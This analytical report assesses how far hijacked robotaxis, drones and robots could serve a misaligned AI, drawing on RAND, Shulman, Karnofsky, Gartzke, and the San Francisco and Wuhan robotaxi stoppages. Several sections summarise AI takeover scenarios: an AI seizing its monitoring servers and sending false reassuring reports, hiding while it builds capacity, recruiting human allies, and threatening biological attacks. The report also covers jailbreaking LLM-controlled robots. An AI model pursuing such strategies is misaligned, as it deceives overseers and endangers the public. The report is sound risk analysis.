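# What hijacked civilian vehicles and drones could physically do, and for how long

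## Which machines can be hijacked and what control over them means

Modern cars, drones and mobile robots have computers that control their motors, and many have a radio link to an owner, a manufacturer or a fleet operator. The link lets a driver find a parked car with a phone, or a company run thousands of taxis without drivers. An intruder who breaks in through the link gains some power to move things in the physical world without having to build a machine. This matters for misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, because such a system starts out with no body.

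How much harm and disruption a misaligned AI could cause with other people's machines, and what would stop it, depends largely on time. The cyber window is the time between an intruder's first hostile use of its access and the loss of that access. The intruder could lose access when, for instance, the manufacturer sends out a patch, a software change that closes the weakness the intruder used. Endurance is how long a machine can act before it needs energy, repair or a person's help. Both affect whether civilian machines could serve as follow-on force, which is physical power that keeps or exploits an advantage first won by a cyberattack.

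A hijacked machine is a civilian vehicle, drone or robot that follows commands from an intruder instead of its owner or operator. This excludes machines whose sensors have been fooled but that still follow their owner's commands. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* gives the example of a stop sign altered so that a car's cameras read it as a speed limit.

This report covers road vehicles, small civilian drones and mobile robots such as pavement delivery carts and robot vacuums. It excludes weapons, trains, ships and airliners. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) treat the machines covered here as one class because each has a digital control system and a body that can move. They warn that a single software update could put millions of these machines under an attacker's control.

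### Four levels of control

"Control" can mean four different things: reading a machine's sensors, disabling it, giving it the ordinary commands its operator could give, and steering it freely.

Someone who can only read a car's location learns when its owner leaves for work and when the house is empty. Reading the location doesn't move the car, and the owner may never notice. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that this kind of access reveals more on mobile machines than on a hacked security camera, because they carry many sensors into places that no fixed camera or microphone covers. Someone with access to the data streams could follow a person's movements around the clock. Such filming is an active effect, meaning that it lasts only while the machine moves, flies or transmits.

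Disabling a machine takes away its use. A car that will not start in a driveway inconveniences one household, but a car disabled in a traffic lane holds up everyone behind it. The blocked lane is a passive effect, meaning one that remains after the machine stops, and the intruder needs no further contact with the car to sustain it.

An intruder using ordinary commands can do what the operator's own screen allows. A robotaxi, which is a taxi that drives itself, accepts a destination and finds its own way there. Remote assistance also relies on limited instructions. Remote staff advise a driverless vehicle when it is unsure how to proceed, but the vehicle does the driving. An intruder with this access could send a car to the wrong address, or fifty cars to the same one, but each would still brake for a pedestrian. The harm would have to come from where the machines go and how many of them go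 there.

Machines that steer freely lack that protection. A child's radio-controlled car, for example, goes wherever its operator steers it, including into a wall. In a driverless car, software detects the road, plans a path and turns the wheels, and the World Economic Forum notes that a break-in at any of these steps can make the vehicle unpredictable. A car that slows when it should speed up is merely disorienting at walking pace, but could kill in dense, fast traffic. Some machines have hardware limits that software cannot override, such as a motor too weak to injure anyone or a mechanical cut-off.

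Accounts of the danger often don't distinguish these levels of control. Vermeer and colleagues, for example, mention traffic jams from disabled cars and collisions from hijacked ones in the same sentence. Causing a jam takes only a stop command, but causing a deliberate collision generally also requires getting past the collision-avoidance software. That added difficulty is a large part of what protects the public from a compromised fleet.

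For some newer robots, there is less of a gap between being able to give orders and being able to steer freely. That gap depends on the machine refusing dangerous orders, and robots that take orders through a large language model inherit the model's weaknesses. One is vulnerability to jailbreaking, in which an input is worded to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Perlo and colleagues cite research that found such weaknesses in commercially available four-legged robots and in driving assistants, with deliberate collisions among the possible results. An intruder who can only talk to such a robot may therefore get some of the effects of free steering without access to its motor controls. This does not apply to every robotaxi or drone, since many do not take spoken or written orders.

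### Ordinary connected cars

An intruder in a carmaker's systems could locate most connected cars and disable some of them, but could not drive them away. A typical connected car has a mobile-phone modem and a few remote functions, which show its location, unlock the doors, warm the cabin and, on some models, block the next engine start after a theft. It has no remote function for driving down a street, because the designers expected a person in the seat to watch the road. An intruder would find it much harder to add that function than to misuse the existing ones.

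The steering and brakes of such cars are still not safe from interference. According to the World Economic Forum, researchers have repeatedly shown that remote access to braking, steering and acceleration is feasible. An intruder with that access might cause a crash while somebody is driving. Moving an empty car across town also requires a steady supply of pictures of the road, something that can interpret them within a fraction of a second, and motors that can turn the wheel and work the brakes on command. A capable AI might interpret the pictures, but it could not make up for cameras or a steering motor that the car lacks.

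More private cars now come with those parts. The Chinese company WeRide runs robotaxis and also sells driver-assistance software to carmakers. *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its third-quarter filing to the Hong Kong exchange, reports deliveries of more than 100,000 sets of the latest version. Cars with such systems fall between ordinary connected cars and robotaxis because they can steer and brake by themselves in some conditions but are designed to have a person in the driver's seat. How hard it would be for an intruder to make one drive off empty probably differs by model.

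### How many machines could move with nobody aboard

Robotaxi companies routinely send cars out with no driver, and their fleets are growing fast. DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) gives the most recent figure for Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet. WeRide and its Chinese rival Pony AI publish their own counts in their third-quarter filings; Pony AI's is *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* gives a total for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

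| Operator | Robotaxis | Date | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 | October 2026 | 20,000 planned by end of 2027 | DiMauro |
| Pony AI | 2,768 | 30 September 2026 | 3,500 planned by end of 2026 | Pony AI |
| WeRide | more than 2,300 | 31 October 2026 | up 26% on the previous quarter | WeRide |
| Apollo Go | more than 1,000 | April 2026 | no target given | Los Angeles Times |

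Together the four fleets have a little over 10,000 cars. Waymo alone plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* also reports an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would require Waymo to double its fleet in about ten weeks, so the plan deserves some caution. WeRide also runs roughly 1,800 other driverless vehicles, including small buses and street sweepers.

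Apollo Go's count is the least certain of the four, especially in Wuhan, long its showcase city. The Los Angeles Times put the Wuhan fleet at "hundreds" of cars. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts it at more than 1,000 as of late 2024, but that number appears in a machine-written summary beside the article. Both figures predate a long interruption in service. A safety review took hundreds of the cars off Wuhan's streets, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). A Chinese technology news report, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), said only in August that the service had reopened, in three districts.

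The total distance driven gives a rough check on the size of the company's whole fleet. Baidu (2026) reported about 34 million autonomous kilometres between July and September, or some 370,000 a day. If a busy robotaxi covers 200 to 300 kilometres a day, which is an assumption and not Baidu's figure, that would take between 1,200 and 1,900 cars.

National totals also overstate how many vehicles an intruder could bring together in one place, because a car in Phoenix could not reach San Francisco the same afternoon. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet by city: more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens each in Denver and San Antonio. Averaged over the service areas in the same list, that is between one and two cars per square kilometre around San Francisco and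 about three in Los Angeles.

Nearly every robotaxi has the equipment to move without a person present, but almost no ordinary connected cars do. At any given time, some robotaxis are charging or being repaired, and some carry a safety driver who can take over, as did some of the Apollo Go cars that residents saw back in Wuhan in July.

Drones and small robots are harder to count in a useful way. Vermeer and colleagues estimated the world's stock of robots by adding up figures for drone sales, self-driving vehicle sales and the mobile robot market. One forecast they cite, from the market researcher ABI Research, has yearly shipments of mobile robots reaching 2.8 million by 2030. But sales and shipments are a poor guide to how many machines an intruder could use on a particular day. Nobody can remotely launch a hobby drone stored with its battery out, while a drone in an automatic dock, a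 weatherproof box where it lands, recharges and takes off again with no one nearby, is available at any hour. Two cities with the same number of registered drones could therefore differ enormously in how many an intruder could use at night. Delivery robots are also available while they are on their rounds, but a locked depot door is enough to hold them overnight.

### One software system, many machines

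Robotaxis in a fleet share systems that could let an intruder affect many cars at once, whereas someone who takes over the radio of one ordinary cab can only give false directions to a driver, who can ignore them. Central servers assign the robotaxis' trips and pass messages between cars and staff. Over-the-air updates, which are new software sent by radio link, often to a whole fleet at once, can replace the program that does the driving. The cars also tend to be copies of one another, so a weakness in one is likely to exist in the rest. In the worst cases described by Vermeer and colleagues, an attacker finds a flaw that many robots have in common and sends all of them instructions. The attacker would not have to guide the machines one at a time, because each would carry out the instructions with its own onboard intelligence.

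How much control an intruder gains depends on which central system they enter. A server that only assigns trips would let them send ordinary commands to every car on the network, but no others. Steering a whole fleet freely would require changing the driving software, and a company can guard its update system far more closely than a booking service that must deal with the public. The argument from shared software is therefore stronger for disabling machines or sending them to the wrong places than for causing mass collisions.

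A fault can affect many vehicles at once, as it did one evening in March 2026, when more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan. That was about one car in ten, based on the larger figure for the city's fleet, so a shared failure does not necessarily stop every vehicle. One company's failure does not usually spread to its competitors, because they run their own software.

These boundaries don't reliably follow ownership. In WeRide's overseas markets, local partners buy the vehicles while WeRide handles the driving technology and remote support itself, so cars with different owners in different countries can depend on the same company's systems. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber, so trip requests pass through a second company before they reach the fleet.

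The public evidence does not show that the large robotaxi stoppages were malicious takeovers. Police in Wuhan blamed the stoppage there on a "system malfunction", and 凤凰网科技 called it a fault in the cloud system. According to The Straits Times, neither Baidu nor the government had published the details as of late July, so the underlying cause remains unclear. An earlier stoppage of Waymo cars in San Francisco followed a power cut.

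Deliberate intrusions have reached many cars at once, but at lower levels of control. In 2010 an intruder used a car dealer's online system in Austin, Texas, to disable more than 100 customers' cars or set off their horns. The system controlled equipment that the dealer had installed in the cars to press buyers who fell behind on payments. In 2022 false bookings on Yandex Taxi sent dozens of human drivers to one Moscow address. Neither intruder steered a car; both used functions that the companies had built for their own business.

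## Three views of what hijacked machines would be worth to an AI

The intruders in Austin and Moscow disrupted the day for many drivers but gained no lasting power. Writers on AI risk and on cyberwar disagree about whether a misaligned AI, with more machines and more skill, could gain such power. Some think hijacked machines could amount to an insurgency. Others think a short burst of force might be enough if it gave the AI time to secure a lasting advantage. Sceptics expect the disruption to end quickly and leave the AI no stronger.

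Only the RAND paper is about hijacked civilian machines. The other works that set out these views cover AI takeover or cyberwar in general, so applying them to a fleet of robotaxis takes some inference.

### Hijacked machines as an insurgency

Vermeer and colleagues compare the projected numbers of robots and AI users worldwide with the size of the US federal workforce, including soldiers, and find the workforce tiny. They conclude that the officials responsible for protecting the public would be "vastly outnumbered" by the robots in the country. They argue that an enemy that used AI to take control of those robots at scale could carry out a catastrophic attack on the United States.

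The comparison has limited value because it pairs the number of robots worldwide with the number of officials in one country. Officials also don't have to stop robots one at a time if a robotaxi company can halt its whole fleet from its control room. The ratio would matter much more if central control failed and crews had to go out to each machine, as they do when a stalled car needs a tow.

A stronger part of the case is that the machines are already close to potential victims. In security work, an "insider threat" is someone who abuses access that an organisation has granted, such as a dishonest employee with a key. Vermeer and colleagues apply the idea to robots. A household robot is already in the house, and people expect to see delivery drones overhead, so an attacker who hijacks one doesn't have to bring in a weapon or an accomplice. The attacker also runs less risk of injury or identification.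 Vermeer and colleagues imagine AI agents that hijack robots for hire, which would turn today's anonymous online threats into physical ones.

They rank the possible effects from intimidation to catastrophic damage. The first two columns of this table summarize their examples, and the third adds what each would require.

| Level | Examples from Vermeer and colleagues | What the examples require |
|---|---|---|
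| Intimidation | Stalking people and their families, extortion | A drone or robot with a camera |
| Violence | Single assaults, a series of them or a continuing campaign | Robots able to hurt people, or cars that an intruder can steer freely |
| Considerable damage | A mass-casualty attack, a terror campaign or an insurgency | Many working machines over a long period, or explosives |
| Catastrophic damage | Several mass-casualty attacks, or general warfare | Explosives, general-purpose robots or both |

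Every threat in their own version of the table comes from people: individuals, organised groups or hostile states. They mention misaligned AI only in the surrounding discussion, where they suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, might coordinate attacks on the same scale as a hostile state if it became misaligned.

Machines already on sale could plausibly produce effects at the lower end of the scale. A drone needs little more than a camera and a charged battery to follow someone home, and it may frighten them even if it never touches them. Small attacks could also add up. Vermeer and colleagues expect a steady stream of assaults to do considerable damage if hijacked robots let hostile social, political or ethnic groups attack each other anonymously.

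Some of the damage might also outlast the attack, even if the hijacking was short. After a large attack, they expect a collapse of trust in robots and a huge effort to find and fix the weaknesses that the attack exploited. In the meantime people would have to do the robots' work, and there might not be enough trained people left if robots had taken over most of those jobs. The aftermath would be far worse in a country that had handed most of its deliveries and repairs to robots than in one with a few thousand robotaxis.

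The upper end of the scale depends on explosives and people to load them, which hijacked cars and small drones don't supply. In the most detailed scenario, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives into a major port district while other vehicles block the roads and driverless locomotives block the railway. The attack would endanger about a million people and disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. The explosives would cause most of the destruction. A robotaxi can't obtain or load explosives, so somebody else would have to. An attacker with explosives and helpers would be dangerous even without robotaxis, which would provide transport and block roads.

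The other worst cases involve robots that can move around, handle objects with skill and run an AGI on their own computers. No robotaxi or camera drone can do all three. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that a hacked Roomba, a robot vacuum, could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid robot. Large drones are an exception, because one could do serious damage just by crashing. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that some may need to be illegal for civilian use.

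Their judgement is milder than "catastrophe" in their title suggests. They say that the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if companies applied them properly. They would allow most specialised robots with few restrictions. They note that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. The paper is best read as a warning about robots that companies may build, though some of the milder dangers already exist.

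"Insurgency" may also be the wrong word for what today's machines could do, though RAND has used it too, for a set of exercises called Robot Insurgency. Insurgents last because they can hide, rest and replace their losses. The word would fit hijacked machines only if they could keep operating for longer than one battery charge while people tried to stop them. Vermeer and colleagues worry about what hijacked robots might do before the authorities regained control, which implies that the authorities eventually would.

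### Brief force that buys time

Even short-lived force could be useful to an AI if it gave the AI time to acquire something that lasts. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, gave a detailed version of this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In his account, the decisive step happens inside computers, before any robot does anything hostile. Developers train, monitor and restrict an AI with software that runs on servers. An AI that took over the servers could change that software and send back reassuring reports, so people would keep believing it was safe while it prepared to take over everything else.

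The AI's next steps depend on whether it can wait. If it can, it stays hidden while people build the data centres and robot factories it needs, and perhaps automate their armies to keep up with a rival country, all with software that the AI has corrupted. The takeover might then consist of an army ignoring its orders. Hijacking today's robotaxis would gain such an AI little, and thousands of cars misbehaving at once would alert people to the problem.

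Shulman also considers an AI that acts early, perhaps because it risks discovery or because newer AIs with other aims are about to replace it. Such an AI is vulnerable because it runs in a small number of giant data centres, which people can find and destroy, and it doesn't yet have machines to defend or replace them. He therefore expects it to favour methods that depend more on knowledge than on equipment, such as stealing money, hiring people under false pretences and designing biological weapons.

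The biological threat is the clearest example of how an AI could buy time. A government that believed an AI could kill most of its citizens might hesitate to destroy the AI's servers. The AI could use the delay to build robots and factories that would survive without people. Shulman told Patel that such a threat wouldn't be enough to take over everything but could hold off many countermeasures. At the time, he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at about one in four or one in five.

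Holden Karnofsky makes a related case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumes only that an AI can do what a skilled person could do from a computer, not that it is cleverer than people, and he asks how many copies of it there might be. Using a framework by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the AI takes about 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (roughly 300 million years), or some 300 million copies for a year each. That number of copies equals about 6% of the world's working-age population, and all of them could be working on the same plan.

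Karnofsky accepts that people could switch the servers off, which would hinder the AIs. He thinks the AIs would look for an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories safely. Human allies, recruited with money, promises or threats, might rent it for them. If the AIs already operated many drones and other military equipment, they might defend territory themselves. He answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by saying that they could recruit people, earn money and operate robots and military equipment remotely.

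Neither Shulman nor Karnofsky argues that hijacked cars or hobby drones would be enough. Shulman lists control of robotic equipment as one possible route among several, along with hacking and bargaining with human factions. Karnofsky mentions AIs that operate large numbers of cars, but in his main scenario they do so because people have put them in charge. Such an AI wouldn't need to break in, and it would be harder to remove than an intruder because the company would have to replace the system that drives its cars.

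Hijacked machines would also be a poor substitute for a biological threat. A biological threat can deter a government for as long as the government believes it, even if the AI never carries it out. A robotaxi fleet has to act to have an effect, and its actions show the company which systems to shut down. A government might leave a data centre standing to prevent the death of most of its citizens, but it seems to have little reason to do so over a few thousand cars that it could stop by other means.

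In a more modest version of the argument, the machines would give the AI hours or days instead of years. Confusion on the roads might slow the people trying to shut the AI down, or occupy officials who would otherwise be looking for it. This could help an AI that needed only a short delay, for example to finish copying itself to computers its pursuers didn't know about, but it wouldn't be enough time to build a factory. Shulman and Karnofsky don't say how much time an AI would need, so their arguments can't establish whether a day's disruption would help.

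An attack could even shorten the time available. Both writers expect a misaligned AI to rely heavily on human allies. Shulman compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local groups hostile to the empire made up most of the invading force. If an AI had just used people's cars against them, it would probably have more trouble recruiting allies, and governments would probably agree on drastic action sooner.

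### Disruption that fades

The sceptical case is older than the current debate about AI. The political scientist Erik Gartzke wrote *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) about conflict between states, with some pages on terrorists. He thinks warnings about cyberwar make the basic mistake of inferring what an attacker will do from what an attacker could do, without asking what the attacker would gain. In one of his examples, any driver waiting at a crossing could kill the people in front with a tap on the accelerator, yet pedestrians walk past with hardly a thought because drivers have no reason to hit them.

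Gartzke argues that force can help an attacker in two ways. It can hurt or frighten opponents until they give in, or it can take and hold what the attacker wants. He considers cyberattacks weak at both. Shutting down a power grid or closing airports may cause huge losses, but engineers will soon restore most of the service at modest expense. The losses then end, and the attacker has taken nothing. Soldiers call it a "soft kill" when a target stops working for a while and then recovers. A soft kill helps only an attacker who uses the interval to do permanent damage, usually with conventional forces.

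Gartzke tests the idea on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which officials often invoke when they warn about cyberattacks. Japan wanted to weaken the US fleet for long enough to seize oil fields in South-East Asia and fortify its gains. He asks the reader to imagine that Japan's bombs could disable ships only for hours, days or perhaps weeks. Japan would then have started a total war without much delaying the American response, so its leaders would almost certainly have preferred not to attack.

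The real attack is an even closer parallel to the argument about gaining time. Japan gained several months and used them to take territory, but the attack also united American opinion behind the war, which Japan went on to lose. A surprise attack that gains time can give the other side a reason to fight much harder.

Threatening an attack can also make it harder to carry out. To make a government believe that it can disable a phone network, an attacker has to prove it, and the proof helps the government find and close the weakness. Gartzke calls cyberattacks "use and lose" capabilities for this reason. Stealth aircraft are different, since a country could know that the United States had them and still be unable to stop them. Anonymity also undermines a threat, because nobody can negotiate with or surrender to an unknown party. A misaligned AI that wanted concessions in return for releasing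 a fleet would have to reveal that it existed and show what it could do, and the company might lock it out before the talks were over.

Gartzke expects cyberattacks to help countries that already have strong armies, because those are the countries able to exploit a temporary advantage. On this reasoning, a misaligned AI starts from a bad position because it has no army. If it used hijacked machines as its follow-on force, it would control them only through the access it had gained by hacking, so the patch that ended its cyberattack could end its physical force at the same time.

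Gartzke's argument about cyberwar applies only partly to vehicles. He expected the effects of cyberattacks to be temporary partly because they don't bomb cities or destroy columns of tanks. Closed roads can be reopened, but a hijacked car could also do permanent harm by killing a pedestrian. He also doubted that cyberattacks could spread terror, since power cuts and frozen bank accounts make people angry rather than terrified, and terrorists need bloodshed and shocking pictures. A car driven into a crowd would supply both. His argument is therefore strongest for jams and closures and weakest for deliberate collisions, which are also much harder for an intruder to cause.

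Even many deaths might not give the AI power, though, and Gartzke would probably reply that terrorists rarely get what they want. His critic Lucas Kello thinks this standard is too strict. *Correspondence*, a later exchange about their disagreement, quotes Kello's view that cyber weapons add to the harms between war and peace. A hijacking that stopped ambulances for a night would be one of those harms, and it could be a disaster for a city even if the AI gained nothing from it.

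Gartzke also writes that cyberattacks will remain a supplement to physical force unless someone finds a way for them to change the balance of power permanently. Shulman tries to describe one, an early cyberattack in which the AI takes over the systems meant to control it. They agree that a temporary advantage has to lead to something lasting, but disagree about whether an attacker could achieve that.

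The journalist Timothy B. Lee has argued that an AI would have great trouble building anything of the sort. Discussing Karnofsky's essay in the comments under one of his own articles on the website Understanding AI, he imagined an AI that had a trillion dollars, could do the work of a million employees and wanted to build an army. Almost anywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. It would have to recruit skilled workers, some of whom would realise what they were making and report it. On a remote island it would first have to build ports and airports, which might take years, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make light weapons but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee conceded that a superintelligent AI might think of something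 he couldn't, but he expected people to notice and stop any such project long before it became a global threat.

That article and Shulman's interview both appeared in 2023. In the discussion beneath the article, one commenter couldn't see how traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones would help anyone take over the world. Another replied that it depends on what the AI wants. Jams and drones won't put robot soldiers on the streets, this commenter said, but an AI that only wanted to influence human affairs might benefit from making it harder for some people to travel or meet. That is a fair point, although an AI that could already hack so widely would have quieter ways to gain influence.

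### When AI could do without people

A misaligned AI that got rid of its human opponents would still need human electricians. This gives people leverage over it that doesn't depend on software patches or police. Hijacked machines would reduce that leverage only if they could do the electricians' work, which robotaxis can't. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee debate how long this dependence will last. They discuss what Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to maintain themselves and grow in number if every person died.

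Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and had earlier called a date five to ten years away plausible in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's pessimism comes from years of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small delivery robots from the company Starship were carrying lunches along the pavements. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He doesn't know exactly why, though he suspects a mixture of engineering, maintenance and thin profits, practical obstacles that don't slow down software.

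Lee thinks humanoid robots face bigger obstacles. Their hands are much clumsier than human hands, and a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce cheap, repairable robots by the hundred million after somebody has a prototype as good as a person.

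Cotra replies that the robots' main problem may be the AI that controls them. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots, or perhaps tens of thousands, and she suspects that better AI would make them much more useful. If so, progress could be faster than the history of delivery carts suggests. She also says there may be routes that don't require humanoid robots, such as tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Lee doesn't rule these out, but he thinks they might take decades to develop.

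They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that aren't in any manual. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this kind of knowledge, since chips are in short supply and automating their production would be profitable. She also expects future AIs to be better at working things out by trial and error.

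The part of the debate most relevant to hijacked machines is how many people an AI would still need. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra thinks the number could fall to thousands well before it reaches zero, with an AI using cameras and earpieces to direct those people in the remaining physical jobs. Lee thinks it would take far more people because the work is scattered around the world, and a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone there.

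If Cotra is right that an AI might need only thousands of workers, it could be dangerous before it was self-sufficient. She points out that a small group of coerced or willing helpers could then be enough. Hijacked machines could also be worth more. A few thousand drones and delivery robots might help to watch or intimidate a few thousand workers in one place, though they could do nothing to control tens of millions spread over every continent. However, the machines would have to do this for years, and the workers would have to be unable to contact anyone outside.

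Hijacked civilian machines could also become irrelevant because an AI has something better. In a separate post, Ajeya Cotra describes a time well after self-sufficiency, when every country depends on a fully automated military and AI systems could take over the world without difficulty if they wanted to. An AI that could use those militaries would have no need for hijacked cars and drones. These might therefore affect the outcome only between the time an AI can break into them at scale and the time it has more capable machines.

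### Four questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement is about the future of AI, and no study of taxis or drones could resolve it. But the three views also depend on four practical questions about the machines, and there is better evidence on those.

Vermeer and colleagues describe harms ranging from a frightened pedestrian to a burning port, and the most that hijacked cars and small drones could do at once lies somewhere in between. It depends on whether an intruder can cause collisions or only stoppages, and on how many machines are within reach of the same city. Hijackings whose worst realistic result was a severe traffic jam would hardly amount to an insurgency. But if they could kill hundreds of people in an evening, Gartzke's comparison with power cuts would seem complacent, regardless of what the AI gained.

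What an AI could do with hijacked machines depends partly on how long they can run without human help. A single evening's attack may need no recharging. A campaign of intimidation needs machines that return day after day, so somebody or something has to charge them, clean their sensors and replace broken parts. Lee's doubts about humanoid robots apply here in a simpler form, because a car with a flat tyre is out of action until a person changes the tyre. If most hijacked machines stop within a day, an AI could use them for a raid but not to hold a place or guard a data centre.

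Response time could matter more than either. Gartzke assumes that people repair the damage quickly, while Vermeer and colleagues worry about what happens before they do. "Quickly" might mean minutes if a company can stop its fleet with one command, or days if the intruder has disabled that command and every car has to be towed. A slow response would help an AI that needed only a short delay. But the machines' batteries could run out before people regained control, so the attack wouldn't always last as long as the response.

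The last question is whether the force would outlast the AI's access to it. Passive effects such as blocked roads can, but the AI could no longer move the stalled cars. An AI trying to buy time might not need the machines to last if, by then, it had gained something it could keep, such as copies of itself on other computers, money, or people willing to work for it. Otherwise, once the cars were cleared away, it would have gained nothing lasting, and people would now be looking for it.

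## Collisions and blocked roads

No one is publicly known to have hijacked a fleet of driverless cars. The best evidence of what such a fleet could do to a city comes from two evenings, one in San Francisco and one in Wuhan, when robotaxis stopped in traffic with no known intruder involved, but these incidents only show how the cars could block roads. No hijacked robotaxi is known to have been crashed deliberately, so any estimate of the harm from collisions has to draw on attacks by human drivers and on how the cars work.

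### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights began to go dark at about noon. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. This worked for several hours, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At some dark junctions, though, a car would ask remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, as a precaution, and wait for an answer. Staff usually answer promptly, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their normal level and a backlog formed. Some cars were left waiting at junctions that were already congested.

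Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to the local news site The Voice of San Francisco. Even if all 70 had been working that evening and ignored every other city, each would have had about 12 cars to look after.

Waymo began calling some cars back at about 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended service and instructed the cars to park or return to their depots. Tow truck operators said they spent hours moving Waymos, and service resumed on Sunday afternoon, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Service resumed later in a few areas that still had no electricity.

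The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. There were only about half that many cars in the area, so the average car stopped about twice, although an account by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, treats the stops as "over 1500" stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion or other people's driving. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to fetch the others, and SFCTA counts at least 63 of these retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage.

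A few cars in the wrong place caused most of the documented harm. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road.

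It's hard to say how much of the evening's gridlock the robotaxis caused. Dark traffic signals would have jammed the streets even without the robotaxis, and the city's rail services were also running at reduced capacity. At a hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

The first explanations of the stoppage were partly guesses. Several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile-phone connection. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith also suggested an overload of requests, the explanation Waymo later gave. He pointed out that a badly managed queue can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He had also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam requires moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

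Waymo says it has removed this weakness. It can now tell the whole fleet that a district has lost power, so cars there don't need to send a query about each dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). But stalled cars could be much harder to clear after a hijacking. During the blackout, Waymo never lost control of its cars, and nearly all of them moved once they received a reply. If an intruder had held them still, people would have had to go out to each one, and the number of cars to fetch might have been closer to 829 than to 63.

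### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The robotaxis in Wuhan were less able to recover. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking the road, and sent traffic officers to join the company's staff at the scene, according to Caixin Global. Cars stood with their hazard lights flashing, some in fast lanes and some in the middle of elevated roads, according to witnesses and passengers in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). A traffic officer said in a video that the failure had affected at least 100 cars, GDN Online reported. A later account by 凤凰网科技 gives 80 to 100.

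Passengers could open the doors, but some were in cars that had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and were afraid to get out. One passenger waited nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police rescued them. Another pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up, and they had to call customer service more than 20 times before anybody answered, according to 凤凰网科技. A third saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but eventually gave up and left because nobody had come, the Los Angeles Times reported.

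Police said that nobody was hurt, but 凤凰网科技 reported several rear-end collisions in which drivers failed to avoid a stationary robotaxi. A command that only stops a car can therefore still cause a crash on a fast road, and similar crashes in future might injure people.

The same article attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and the company's cloud system. This triggered a "minimal-risk strategy", a rule for what a car does when it can't continue normally, which in this case was to stop on the spot. Baidu has not confirmed this. If the article is right, a lost connection was enough to turn about 100 working cars into obstacles. In June, officials finished a draft of a compulsory Chinese safety standard that would require a car to handle an unstable connection by itself instead of relying on remote staff.

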